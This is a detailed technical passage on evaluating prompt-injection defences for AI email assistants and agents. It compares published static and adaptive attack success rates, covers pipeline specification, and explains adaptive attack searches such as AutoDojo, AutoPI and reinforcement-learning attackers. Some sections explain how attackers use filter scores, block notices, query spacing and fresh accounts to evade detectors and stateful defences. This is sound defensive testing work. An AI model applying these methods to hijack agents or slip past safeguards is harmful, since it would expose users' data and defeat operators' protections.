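The highest attack success rate against the undefended model also rose, from 46.2% under static attack to 57.5% under adaptive attack, even though there was no defence to adapt to. Some of that rise may come from stronger search and some from easier cases, but the published rates don't show how much each contributed.

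For defences with low static rates, the selection could account for most of the apparent gap. The best static attack got past PIGuard in 24 of 420 cases (5.7%), and the best adaptive attack in 20 of 40 (50%). If the selected 40 included 12 of the 24 static successes, the static rate on those cases would be 30%, and the gap would shrink from 44 points to 20. If they included all 24, the static rate would be 60% and the gap would be negative. That extreme is unlikely, but it is consistent with the published totals, as it is for MELON (25 static and 12 adaptive successes) and MetaSecAlign (19 and 10).

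The adaptive rate can't be extended to the full set either. Twenty successes in the 40 selected cases show only that the rate across all 420 is at least 4.8%, because nobody ran the search on the other 380. The static runs already include the selected cases, so the best remedy is for He and colleagues to recount the static successes on those 40. They could then publish a fair gap between the static and adaptive rates without a new experiment.

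Their adaptive rates also seem too low. When the model had no defence, at least one of six simple static attacks had succeeded in each of the 40 cases. Trying those six texts in turn should therefore have succeeded in all 40, but the strongest search succeeded in 23. As with the AutoDojo results, the search would have looked stronger if it had kept the old attacks that worked.

Defences can still be compared within the adaptive test, where each faced the same 40 cases. The strongest attack succeeded in 50.0% of cases against PIGuard, nearly as many as the 57.5% against the undefended model, but in only 25.0% against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues measured a far higher rate, 96%, against the same training method, using a similar search with four times as many queries on a much larger model.

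### A developer's own tests and a layered pipeline

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested defences for the company's own Gemini 2.0 model, first with non-adaptive attacks and then with adaptive ones. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, they concluded that small changes to an attack could defeat many of the defences that had done well on their static test set.

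Shi and colleagues tuned their attacks on invented conversations and private data, then tested them on examples the attacker had not seen, so the attacks had to work on users in general. This answers one possible objection to the results of Nasr and colleagues, which is that a real attacker can't tailor a text to each victim. Shi and colleagues also found that models which follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, so an operator who upgrades to a more capable model can't assume it is safer.

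These tests ran directly on the model, without the additional safeguards around Google's products. They show how wrong a static test can be about one component, but they don't measure the deployed product's evasion rate.

A layered pipeline can also appear fully robust when tested only with existing attacks. In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues attacked a pipeline of filters around a model. They report that the best existing attack succeeded 0% of the time, attacks transferred from a substitute 33%, and attacks optimised on the pipeline itself 71%.

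The main prompt-injection results are easier to compare when listed with their cases and feedback. The rates from He and colleagues are the highest for any single attack.

| Source | Defence and model | Static | Adaptive | Cases | What the attacker saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | None, GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 80 | The agent's output |
| Nasr and colleagues | MetaSecAlign, Llama-3.3 70B | 5% | 96% | 80 | The agent's output |
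| Nasr and colleagues | Spotlighting, Gemini-2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 80 | The agent's output |
| Nasr and colleagues | PIGuard, Gemini-2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 80 | The agent's output, detector scores and flags |
| Ma and colleagues | PIGuard, GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 28.0% | 389 | Number of successes |
| Ma and colleagues | DataFilter, GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 33.4% | 389 | Number of successes |
| Ma and colleagues | Progent, GPT-4o-mini | 8.2% | 7.7% | 389 | Number of successes |
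| He and colleagues | PIGuard, Qwen3-4B | 5.7% | 50.0% | 420 static, 40 adaptive | The agent's actions and whether the attack worked |

### Defences that held up better

In Ma and colleagues' tests, the most resistant defences restrict what the agent can do and don't need to recognise malicious text. CaMeL has one language model write a program from the user's request alone, before any outside material arrives. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't call tools, and fixed rules check where the contents of each tool call came from. Under the adaptive search, CaMeL's evasion rate was between 0.0% and 1.8% on all five models. ROPE blocks a sensitive tool call if a key value in it came from untrusted content. On GPT-4o-mini, its evasion rate was 6.4% under the template and 4.4% under the search.

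A low attack success rate is more convincing when the defence's design explains it. Rewording an injection can get it past a filter, but it doesn't change where a bank account number came from, so a rule based on the number's source can still block the attack. A rule that is too permissive leaves an opening however well the rest of the system works.

Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. This was sensible for a test of attacks, but the twelve defences they tested therefore don't include the kind most likely to survive. Nasr and colleagues recommend testing such designs on tasks where the agent must rely partly on outside material to decide what to do. On those tasks, a plan made in advance must either let the agent do more or leave the user's request unfinished.

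The restrictions reduce how many ordinary tasks an agent completes. With CaMeL, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed 26.3%, compared with 66.7% without a defence. With Progent, it completed 63.2% on AgentDojo but only 6.7% on AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks. An agent that completes almost nothing gives an attacker few opportunities, so Progent's evasion rate of 12.7% on AgentDyn is weak evidence of robustness. ROPE did better on AgentDyn, with 43.3% of tasks completed and an evasion rate of 2.9%, but some of the researchers who built the test also developed ROPE.

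Progent uses an auxiliary language model to write and update its rules. To save money on the AgentDojo tests, Ma and colleagues searched for attacks using one auxiliary model and tested the final attacks using another. The attack was therefore partly a transfer attack, and they describe the resulting success rate as a lower bound.

Training can help too. RETA, built by He and colleagues, trains a model on varied attacks and rewards it for checking each action against the user's request. On Qwen3-4B, none of their six adaptive attacks succeeded in more than 7.5% of the 40 selected cases, while the undefended model's worst result was 57.5%. The RETA-trained model completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks, close to the undefended model's 61.9%.

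That 7.5% is the success rate of the strongest single attack, but a real attacker could try all six. The strongest attack succeeded three times on Qwen3-4B and the six together succeeded seven times, so at least one attack worked on between 7.5% and 17.5% of cases, depending on how much the successes overlapped. This is still far better than no defence. But the same attacks missed many vulnerable cases on the undefended model, so a stronger search might find considerably more successful attacks.

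CounterSteer, the defence that alters a model's internal activations, also kept part of its advantage under adaptive attack. Russinovich reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded 17.5% of the time with the defence and 67% without it. A 17.5% success rate is still high for an action such as sending money. Like He and colleagues, Russinovich tested his own defence, and independent researchers have often broken defences that survived their designers' adaptive attacks.

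Shi and colleagues found that training Gemini on attacks made it harder to hijack without noticeably weakening its other abilities, contrary to a common belief that such training always damages a model. But nobody can list every possible attack for Gemini to learn from, so they also recommend adding defences around it.

For images, adversarial training has a better record against black-box attackers. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) found that recent black-box attacks had limited success even against classifiers with simple adversarial training. A low evasion rate in such a test can be accurate for that attacker even if the classifier has many weak spots that an attacker with the weights could find, as Wang and colleagues did.

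## Fixing the system under test and the attacker's access

Two competent tests measured evasion rates of 71% and 28% for PIGuard, largely because the researchers chose different models, cases and attackers. An operator can avoid this ambiguity by writing down, before anyone runs an attack, which system is under test, what the attacker can see and do, and how much the defences may degrade ordinary service. An operator who makes these choices after seeing the results can easily drift towards the ones that give a good number.

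### Recording the pipeline

The operator needs to record every component that could change the outcome of an attack, and then leave it alone until the test ends. For the email assistant, the record might look like this:

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | Which emails the software fetches, how many, and how it marks them as untrusted |
| Injection filter | Version, threshold, and what happens to a flagged email |
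| Model | Exact version, system prompt, randomness setting, maximum output length |
| Tools | Names, descriptions, permissions, and which actions need the user's confirmation |
| Final check | Rules or classifier version, and threshold |
| Account limits | Queries and messages per hour, grounds for a ban, and how long any query history lasts |

One of these settings, maximum output length, can hide successful attacks even though it seems unrelated to security. Some models write thousands of words of reasoning before they call a tool. If the limit cuts them off first, the tool call never happens and the checking program records a failed attack. Russinovich found that his test software's old default of 768 tokens (word fragments) per turn was too short for this reason, and used at least 4,096 for nearly all his agent tests. He still treats his measured success rates as lower bounds. The test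 should use the same limit as the deployed system.

It also helps to be able to prove that nobody edited the specification later. Russinovich released his main settings and hypotheses as files with digital fingerprints, which change if anyone alters the file. But a fingerprint doesn't show when the file was written, and his only evidence of the order of events was his own run logs. An operator can show that the file came first by giving its fingerprint to an auditor before the first attack.

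An outside supplier that hosts the model may change it during the test without notice. The tester can send the same small set of inputs every day and pause the test if the responses change more than usual.

### Production or a replica

In a production test, the attacker faces the exact system that customers use. But a successful attack might send real mail or expose real data, and heavy testing could slow the service for them. The usual alternative is a replica with fake mailboxes and tools that record each call without carrying it out. The tester can reset the replica after every attempt. The results apply to production only to the extent that the two systems behave alike.

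To check this, the tester can send identical inputs through both and compare the outputs of each component. A fixed classifier should give the same score on both, apart from rounding. The comparison should include inputs that score close to the threshold, because a rounding difference can change the decision there. For the language model, the tester should first compare production with itself to learn how much its behaviour varies between runs.

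That variation can be considerable. Russinovich ran Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of hardware, with no attack or defence, and it completed 15 of 56 ordinary tasks on one and 13 on the other. A replica that differed from production by two tasks in 56 could therefore be faithful, or could have a fault too small for 56 tasks to reveal.

A replica that matches production on ordinary traffic may still differ on the unusual inputs that a search produces. The tester should therefore submit a sample of the finished attacks to production, including both attacks that worked on the replica and attacks that failed, with a harmless goal such as sending a message to the tester's own address. If the attacks that worked on the replica mostly fail in production, the replica probably lacks a defence that production has. If the attacks that failed on the replica succeed in production, the replica is stricter than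 production, and the test has underestimated the evasion rate.

Some defences compare each query with earlier ones, so they can't detect much in a replica that has only just started. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues therefore filled one such defence's history with 256 queries before starting their attack.

### Why filter miss rates don't multiply

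McKenzie and colleagues write the kind of pipeline they attacked in *STACK* as a function. Let x be the input, m the model, and f_in and f_out the two filters, each of which gives a score between 0 and 1. The filters block anything that scores at or above their thresholds, t_in and t_out. The pipeline P is then

P(x) = m(x) if f_in(x) < t_in and f_out(m(x)) < t_out

P(x) = a refusal otherwise

For the email assistant, x is the user's request together with the retrieved emails, and m(x) is an answer or a tool call. This simplifies the system, because an agent takes several steps and the filters apply at each one.

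An attack reaches its goal only if it passes the input filter, makes the model do what the attacker wants, and passes the output filter. For attacks drawn from some collection, the probability is

P(passes input filter) × P(model obeys, given that it passed) × P(passes output filter, given both)

The second and third factors apply only to attacks that got through the earlier stages. Operators often measure each component separately on a full set of attacks instead. Multiplying the resulting numbers gives the right answer only if the components fail independently.

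Suppose a tester has 1,000 malicious emails that the model would obey, and each filter on its own misses 100 of them. The combined miss rate depends on how far the two sets of 100 overlap:

| Overlap between the misses | Emails that both filters miss | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| What independence would give | 10 | 1% |
| Half | 50 | 5% |
| Complete | 100 | 10% |

In general, if the filters miss shares a and b of the attacks, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, together they miss

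ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

When a and b are both 10%, the combined miss rate is 1% + 9% × ρ, so even a correlation of 0.2 raises it from 1% to 2.8%.

Filters with similar designs are likely to miss the same attacks. Three of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues attacked were versions of BERT, a small language model, trained on harmless prompts and known attacks; the fourth was proprietary. The researchers report that their attacks still worked when they combined several guardrails. McKenzie and colleagues reduced one source of overlap by choosing output filters that see only the model's response, so text that fooled the input filter doesn't reach the output filter directly. The attacker can still influence what the model writes.

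Dependence can also help the defender. In the LLMail-Inject contest, the wording most likely to make the assistant obey was also more likely to trigger a detector. Multiplying the separate rates would overestimate the evasion rate, so the calculation can be wrong in either direction.

A more serious problem is that a miss rate is measured on a fixed collection of attacks, and an attacker doesn't draw from that collection at random. Once attackers find one email that both filters miss, they know where to look for more. Such emails can therefore be very rare in a test set and still be easy to find by searching.

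The tester can measure how much the filters overlap by recording every filter's verdict on every attack, even when an earlier filter has already blocked it. This shows whether a second filter catches attacks that the first misses, but the tester can only measure the evasion rate by attacking the whole pipeline.

### What the attacker sees

Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. One kind of black-box attacker sees the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs, and the other sees only the finished text or label.

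These levels describe access to a single model, but a pipeline has several components, so McKenzie and colleagues use two scales. *Opacity* is how much the attacker can see of each component, from full access to the weights down to only an accept or reject decision. *Separability* is whether the attacker can reach the components individually. With separable access, the attacker can query each component alone. With semi-separable access, every query goes through the whole pipeline, but the attacker can tell which component blocked it. With inseparable access, the attacker sees only what the pipeline as a whole does.

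For the email assistant, the feedback signal could take any of these forms:

| What a query reveals | Example | How it helps the search |
|---|---|---|
| Filter score | 0.83, with a threshold of 0.80 | Each rewrite is measurably closer or further away |
| Generated text | A summary that mentions the planted request but doesn't act on it | The attacker can judge partial progress |
| Which component blocked | A notice from the injection filter | The attacker can work on one component at a time |
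| Block notice | A general refusal | The attacker knows that some defence reacted |
| Success or failure only | The message arrives or it doesn't | Failed attempts all look the same |

Nasr and colleagues explain that an attacker who learns only whether each attempt succeeded can't tell which failed attempts were promising, so the search becomes close to random guessing. They used a second language model to score each attempt from 1 to 10 based on the target's output. A tester who withholds the generated text from the attacker when real users can see it may therefore make the pipeline look safer than it is.

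Giving the attacker more access than the deployed system allows can also make a test misleading. Some image defences alter the scores they report so that an attack that is improving appears to be getting worse. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) tested an earlier defence of this type, which kept a classifier's accuracy at 61.7% under a standard attack but only 41.5% when the attacker reversed direction whenever progress stalled. They propose a stronger version, but note that it makes no difference to an attacker who sees only the final label. If the deployed system never shows scores, a test that supplies them overstates the protection such a defence gives users.

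The operator should check what the real product reveals rather than rely on its design documents. McKenzie and colleagues found that the interface to Claude Opus 4 revealed which component had blocked a query, and that an attacker could work this out for GPT-5 by comparing successive queries. Response time can also reveal the component, because the system responds sooner when the first filter stops a request. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike and running every stage even after one has flagged the request. Running every stage would also give the tester the verdicts needed to measure overlap between stages.

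It isn't clear how much this would help. The researchers' attack succeeded about twice as often when the attacker could see which component had blocked each query as when they built it on a substitute pipeline. But the two attacks differed in other ways, and to save time the researchers used individual components of the target to choose the best attacks built on the substitute.

An attacker who emails a prompt injection to someone else may learn only whether the message arrived. But they can usually open their own account with the same assistant, send malicious emails to themselves, and see everything a user sees. Unless the operator controls who can get an account, the user's view is therefore the realistic feedback signal for the attacker's search.

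### What the attacker knows beforehand

The specification should fix what the attacker knows beforehand as well as what feedback it receives. Nasr and colleagues' search against MELON did considerably better when the attacker knew how the defence worked. They recommend that companies give human testers the details of every defence in the system, which follows Kerckhoffs' principle.

Russinovich tested CounterSteer against attackers with increasing access. The weakest attacker could only submit text and see the output. A second attacker had the model's public weights and the published method, rebuilt the defence from them, and used gradients to optimise attacks on that copy. The strongest attacker received the exact vector that the deployed defence subtracts from the model's activations, and computed gradients through the defended model.

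Comparing these attackers shows whether a defence depends on secrecy. The rebuilt vector was almost identical to the real one (a cosine of about 0.975), so keeping the real one secret would have given little protection. With the exact vector, the attacker succeeded in 2 of 52 cases, while the same attack texts succeeded in 22 of 52 on the undefended model, so the defence still worked after its details were public.

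However, the attacker with the least access, who tried 24 wordings on each sample, succeeded on a larger share of samples than the one with the exact vector. The samples and the number of attempts differed, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. But the attackers with gradients could only add text to the end of an injection, while the black-box search could reframe the whole request. The black-box test is therefore still needed even when a system does well against a white-box attacker.

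### Rate limits, bans and query histories

Searching for an attack often means sending many similar inputs. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed that defenders keep a history of queries and look for sequences that resemble such a search. Some later defences reject any query that is too similar to an earlier one, and others ban the account that sent it. The history can cover one account or all users.

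In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) attacked four of these defences and left them running throughout. One of them, Blacklight, keeps a single history for all users and had stopped every standard attack. The researchers' adaptive attack sent trial queries and used the rejections to learn how different two inputs had to be to get through, then spaced out its search accordingly. Against each of the three defences that reject queries, at least one version of the attack succeeded on 99% or more of the samples in every dataset. When Blacklight ran together with another of the three, one version still succeeded 95% of the time.

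Blacklight made the attack slower. On small images, one type of search needed about 1,500 queries instead of 900. At typical prices for commercial image classifiers, the extra queries cost the attacker less than a dollar.

The fourth defence banned accounts. Feng and colleagues beat it with standard attacks by moving to a new account after each ban. They succeeded on 98% to 100% of images and needed between 2 and 21 accounts on average, depending on the attack. The protection from a ban therefore depends on how hard it is to open a new account. Registering 21 free accounts is a minor nuisance, but needing a verified identity for each one could stop many attackers.

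Designers of three newer defences then claimed that Feng and colleagues' attack never succeeded against their systems. Ali and colleagues ran a version of it against the strongest of the three, AdvQDet, and it also never succeeded, because the defence flagged every query after the first three. The attack had been adapted to earlier defences, not to AdvQDet. Ali and colleagues then designed a new attack specifically for AdvQDet. With the same limit on image changes that AdvQDet's designers had used, it succeeded on 21% of images in one run and 39% after nine restarts. With more restarts and larger changes, it reached 75.5%.

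Restarts matter because operators can't let a history grow forever. They have to clear it, in some designs every 24 hours, and an attacker who is detected can stop and begin again after the reset. Ali and colleagues recommend that tests of these defences allow restarts, measure false alarms, try different types and sizes of image change, and include an attack designed for the defence being tested.

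All of these results come from image and malware classifiers. An attacker can reword an email much more freely than they can alter an image, and may need far fewer attempts, so the figures don't show how well a query history would protect an email assistant.

If the deployed pipeline has rate limits, bans or a query history, the main test should include them and give the attacker a stated number of accounts and days. Suppose an assistant allows 50 queries a day per account and a search needs 800 queries for one case. An attacker with one account would need 16 days, but an attacker with ten would finish on the second day. Readers can learn little from an evasion rate measured "with rate limits on" unless they know how many accounts and days the attacker had.

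The operator should also report a second result, on the same cases, with these limits switched off. The limits slow the search for an attack but do little against a finished one, which may need only a single email. An attacker could prepare one by searching on a substitute system or by waiting out the limits. The second result estimates the most such an attacker could achieve with that search. If it is much worse than the first, the system's safety depends heavily on how hard it is to get more accounts or more time.

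### Fixing what the defences may cost

A pipeline that refuses every request has an evasion rate of zero. The specification therefore needs a maximum false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs that the defences block) and a minimum share of ordinary tasks that the assistant must still complete. The operator must set both before the test. Otherwise, they may be tempted to make a filter stricter after each successful attack and notice the effect on users only later.

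Russinovich's measurements on gpt-oss-20b, using AgentDojo's static attacks, show how misleading the security figure can be without the other one:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% |
| PromptGuard-2 | 20.5% | 100% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% |
| DeBERTa filter | 3.4% | 47.2% |
| PIGuard | 1.1% | 58.2% |
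| Tool filter | 0.0% | 10.9% |

The tool filter looks perfect if one reads only the middle column, but it leaves an assistant that can do almost nothing.

To compare pipelines fairly, McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the thresholds until every pipeline refused 15% of a set of harmless queries. They consider 15% far too high for most real products, so their tests favoured the defender. An operator can use the same method with a refusal rate that users would tolerate, setting the thresholds on harmless inputs that are not used again in the test.

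The limit on false positives should apply to the whole pipeline, because they accumulate across filters. Two filters that each block 5% of harmless emails block between 5% and 10% together. To keep the total at 5%, the operator usually has to make each filter more lenient, which makes it miss more attacks. This can cancel part of the apparent benefit of a second filter.

Small changes in the false-positive rate can affect many people. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analyses mathematically how query-history defences trade detection against false alarms. When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight's threshold stricter, false positives rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of about a million images. At those rates, a service with a million queries a day would wrongly reject 9,000 of them instead of 2,000. Every version of their attack still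 succeeded more than 63% of the time.

The harmless inputs also need to resemble the product's real traffic. Ali and colleagues found that on traffic-sign images, which look much alike, AdvQDet wrongly flagged 91% of those showing one speed-limit sign. With a less sensitive threshold, it still flagged 32%. An email assistant could have a similar problem, since thousands of users may ask for a summary of the morning's messages in nearly the same words.

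Russinovich also required that his defended models keep acting on harmless requests. If the undefended model sometimes took no action, the defended one could not do so more often. This rule set no limit for tests where the undefended model always acted, and he had not chosen a separate one. He reported the rates instead, none of them above 5.8%. An operator can avoid this gap by setting an absolute limit, such as letting at most 3% of harmless requests end without an answer or action.

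The program that measures usefulness needs checking too. AgentDojo's checkers marked some of gpt-oss-20b's correct answers as wrong because they contained unusual space and dash characters. With CounterSteer on, the model appeared to keep 85.2% of its usefulness, but the figure rose to 94.4% after Russinovich converted those characters to ordinary ones. An operator who required at least 90% would have rejected the defence because of this measurement error.

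## Running the search against the live pipeline

Once the operator has fixed the pipeline and the attacker's access, the tester can start the search. It is a short loop:

```
history = old attacks, each scored on the live pipeline
while enough queries remain for another candidate:
    candidate = a new attack, written with the help of history
    submit candidate to the whole pipeline, once for each case
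    score = number of cases in which it reached the goal
    add candidate, score and feedback to history
    rank history, and show only the best entries to the next round
return history
```

AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues' program, follows this pattern. Suppose the attacker wants the email assistant to send out the profit forecast, and can plant text in one email that the assistant will read during several different user requests. AutoDojo starts with the static template and the output of two earlier attack programs, and ranks them by the number of requests in which each one works. A language model then receives the top five with their counts, explains why some did better than others, guesses what kind of defence is running, and recommends a next step.

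In a separate call, the model writes one new injection. It normally changes one element of a successful injection, combines two successful ones, or rewrites one to match the surrounding document. If nothing has worked yet, it tries an approach that isn't on the list. AutoDojo also forces a change of approach when recent rounds have brought no improvement. It stops after six rounds.

A six-round search can take far more than six queries because each attack is tried on every user request. With 12 requests, scoring five old attacks takes 60 runs of the assistant, and scoring the six new ones, one per round, takes another 72. The tester should report all 132 runs as the query budget.

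Some runs will fail for reasons unrelated to the attack, such as a lost connection. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) counts these runs against the budget but hides them from the model that writes the attacks. Otherwise the model might abandon a promising text because of a network fault.

### How queries replace gradients

An image classifier shows most simply how an attacker can search without the weights. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.900 that an image shows a stop sign, and the attacker wants to lower it. An attacker with the weights can calculate how the probability responds to every pixel. A black-box attacker can measure it by submitting the image twice, with one pixel two brightness levels higher and then two levels lower. If the probabilities are 0.896 and 0.904, the slope for that pixel is

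(0.896 − 0.904) / 4 = −0.002 per brightness level

so making the pixel brighter helps the attacker. Measuring every pixel this way takes 1,568 queries for a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, and 301,056 for a colour image of 224 by 224. The attacker has to repeat the measurements after each step, because the slopes change.

Random search needs only one query per step, far fewer than estimating a gradient. The attacker changes a random group of pixels, keeps the change if the probability falls, and undoes it otherwise. Each step is usually worse than a gradient step, but the attacker can take many more steps with the same number of queries.

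If the classifier returns only its final label, most small changes to an image have no effect that the attacker can see. The attacker can then start from an image that the classifier already misclassifies and move it gradually towards the original, keeping each step only if the label stays wrong. The search uses the remaining distance to the original as its score, since the classifier doesn't provide one.

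Random search also works on text. In one of the attacks that Shi and colleagues ran on Gemini, the program adds random tokens to a plainly worded request and keeps them if they raise the probability of the tool call the attacker wants. This attack needs the model's probabilities, or a way to estimate them, and many products don't show them.

### Searching on success or failure alone

AutoDojo gets a graded score from yes-or-no results by testing each text in several cases. For an attack x, the score is the number of cases c in which it reaches the goal through pipeline f:

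score(x) = Σ S(f, x, c)

With 12 user requests, the score can range from 0 to 12. A text that works nine times is clearly a better starting point than one that works once, but a single try of each might have ranked them the other way round. Ma and colleagues also consider this feedback realistic. An attacker who redirects payments to their own account can count the payments that arrive, even without learning how many attempts failed.

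Counting successes doesn't help when every candidate scores zero. Shi and colleagues therefore gave partial credit based on the *edit distance* between the model's response and the exact tool call that the attacker wanted. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one piece of text into another. For example, a response that calls the right tool with the right address but leaves out a nine-character passport number is nine edits from the target. An ordinary summary might be hundreds of edits away. Both attempts fail, but the search can rank the first one higher.

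They first tried using a language model to judge partial success, as is usual in jailbreak research, but it didn't help because an injection either causes the right tool call or doesn't. They then chose edit distance. But Nasr and colleagues used a language model judge in their search and had very high success rates, so whether a judge helps probably depends on the task and on what the judge looks for.

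When the injection filter stops emails before the model reads them, edit distance can't distinguish between the blocked attempts because they all produce the same response. The search then needs a block notice or a filter score to tell them apart.

### One attack for each case, or one for many

The tester has to decide whether the attacker may write a different text for each case. Damianakis and Psounis's AutoPI attacks each case separately and gives the attacking model the user's request. AutoDojo searches for one text that works across different requests. Shi and colleagues also wanted one text for many users. They created 2,000 prompts, tried each candidate on random batches of 25 to 50, and tested the finished attacks on 500 examples held out from the search.

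Tailored attacks can only do better, provided both searches find the best attacks available and outcomes are deterministic. For n cases,

max over x of (1/n) Σ S(f, x, c) ≤ (1/n) Σ max over x of S(f, x, c)

Suppose there are ten cases, and one email succeeds in cases 1 to 4 and another in cases 4 to 7. Either email alone succeeds in 40% of the cases, but an attacker who can choose the right one for each case succeeds in 70%.

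Ma and colleagues measured part of this difference by giving AutoDojo data on which user tasks each injection had succeeded on, so that it could optimise for each task. Its success rate on the Travel suite rose from 8.6% to 15.7% against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini.

The evasion rate counts cases, so an operator who wants to know how many an attacker could win should allow attacks tailored to each case. A test with one shared text measures how much damage a single email could do if the attacker sent it to every user. Each search can also use results from the other. Whenever the attacker wins a case, the tester can try the same text on all the others, using one query for each.

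### What each method needs and what it costs

The methods differ mainly in how they produce the next candidate. The query counts for random and tree search are for attacks that steal a passport number from an undefended Gemini 2.0 model. The random search count is for attacks through the model's email tool, and the tree search count is for attacks through its calendar tool.

| Method | How it produces the next attack | What it needs | Example of the cost |
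|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Makes random edits and keeps those that improve the score | A score that responds to small edits | 12,519 and 125,188 queries (Shi and colleagues) |
| Evolutionary search with a language model | Rewrites and combines the best attacks so far | A capable writing model and a rough ranking | Up to 800 queries per case (Nasr and colleagues) |
| Tree search with a language model | Writes several versions of each promising attack and drops the weakest branches | A writing model and a score for failed attempts | 2,700 and 4,320 queries (Shi and colleagues) |
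| Reinforcement learning | Trains the attacking model to produce texts like those that succeeded | A model the tester can train, graphics processors (GPUs) and many trial runs | About 90,000 queries for training (Damianakis and Psounis) |

Using a language model to propose edits saves queries because it can make sensible changes to a whole sentence, whereas most random edits are useless. Shi and colleagues estimate that a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash cost under $10. For comparison, Nasr and colleagues describe a standard gradient-based attack that uses 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to optimise a 20-token suffix. They consider gradient methods unreliable for language models and generally recommend working directly with text.

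Reinforcement learning is least efficient at the beginning. If every attempt fails, the reward is always zero and the attacker learns nothing. The program Climbing the Hill deals with this by training its attacker against a series of increasingly robust models. Damianakis and Psounis, who compared the program with their own, estimate that its three training stages would take about 78 GPU-hours on their hardware.

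Once trained, the attacker is fast. In Climbing the Hill, it succeeded in 42.6% of cases on its first attempt, about as many as one version of AutoPI did after 529 attempts. But over 99% of the trained attacker's successful attacks included some claim of authority. If an operator added a filter that recognised those claims, the attacker might fail, and the pipeline would look much stronger than it was until somebody retrained the attacker.

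AutoPI was designed to avoid that narrowness. It works through a published list of 132 ways to construct an injection, writes one attack for each, and then rewrites the failures. Its successful attacks covered 31 of the list's 34 broader techniques, compared with 21 for Climbing the Hill. Given the same 529 attempts, a simpler version that only rewrote the static template succeeded in more cases (67.0%). The broad search is more useful for finding what needs fixing, and the narrow one for estimating how often an attacker can get through.

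### Two comparisons at equal budget

Ma and colleagues let AutoDojo and the four earlier attack programs run the target agent the same number of times. On GPT-4o-mini without a defence, AutoDojo succeeded in 52.4% of cases and the best of the others in 23.1%. Against PIGuard, the figures were 28.0% and 18.1%. AutoDojo did best against every defence except DRIFT, which checks the agent's actions against a plan, and ROPE, where it tied with another program.

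Two of the other programs use reinforcement learning and had to fit all their training into those few runs. When Ma and colleagues trained them for as long as their designers recommend, both improved against nearly every defence, but AutoDojo still did best against eight of the ten.

Damianakis and Psounis gave each program the same amount of compute instead. Their target was the open-weights model Qwen3.6-35B with no added defence. They used the four AgentDojo suites, but AutoDojo doesn't support Workspace, the hardest.

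| Program | Attempts per case | Cases won, without Workspace | Cases won, all four suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static template | 1 | 24.6% | 10.4% |
| AutoDojo | 99 per injection point, then 5 repeats | 62.2% | Not run |
| AutoPI, working through the list | 529 | 73.6% | 42.9% |
| PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies beforehand | 32 | 81.7% | 57.3% |
| AutoPI, rewriting the template | 601 | 86.9% | 68.2% |
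| Climbing the Hill | 41 | 96.9% | 84.1% |

AutoDojo did poorly here even though it used about three times its share of the compute. But it had to find texts that worked for several user tasks, while AutoPI could tailor each attack and read a transcript of what the agent had done. In both comparisons, the researchers were also testing their own program against other people's.

The ranking also depends on how the budget is measured. An AutoPI attempt uses little compute, so an equal compute budget gives AutoPI hundreds of attempts and PIMiner 32. With 100 attempts, PIMiner won 65.4% of cases, nearly as many as the better version of AutoPI won with 601. If the pipeline limits queries, PIMiner would probably be more dangerous.

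Climbing the Hill could make 41 attempts only because Damianakis and Psounis spread its training time over all the attempts it made on two benchmarks. The whole budget was 51 GPU-hours, so counting all 78 hours of training against this one test would have left no time for the attack. An operator who tests every new version can spread the training time in the same way, but for a single test an untrained search may be the better choice.

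### Telling a strong defence from a weak search

A low evasion rate can mean that the pipeline is hard to attack or that the search was poor. Running the same search with the defences switched off helps the tester tell which. The four earlier programs in Ma and colleagues' comparison do badly on this check, since their best result was 23.1%, far below the static template's 58.6%. At that budget, a low success rate for any of them against a defended pipeline would be very weak evidence of robustness.

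The attacker can't succeed in some cases because the agent isn't able to do what the attacker wants. Ma and colleagues left out the Workspace suite because their agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of its cases. Damianakis and Psounis estimated a ceiling by giving the model the attacker's task as if the user had asked for it, and counting the cases in which it succeeded at least once in 50 runs. The tester should compare the search's results on the undefended system with this ceiling.

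If the model itself resists nearly every attack, the check can't show whether the search is effective. The tester can then put a more easily misled model behind the same filters. If the search fails there too, it is probably faulty.

The tester can check whether the search works with the defences running by planting a weakness for it to find. On a copy of the email assistant, the tester could make the filter skip any email laid out as a delivery notice, without telling whoever runs the search. If the search finds the gap in 18 of 20 cases, it can at least find gaps of that kind, but if it finds the gap in only three, it has probably missed real ones too. The tester should plant several weaknesses of varying difficulty, because a search that finds an obvious one may still miss subtle ones.

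The tester should also plot the share of cases won against the number of queries. If the curve is still rising when the budget ends, the evasion rate mostly reflects where the tester stopped. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo won 26.0% of cases after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. The last six rounds added more than the four before them, so the search hadn't finished. The Banking and Slack suites had levelled off by round six, while Travel made most of its gains afterwards, a difference the overall figures don't show.

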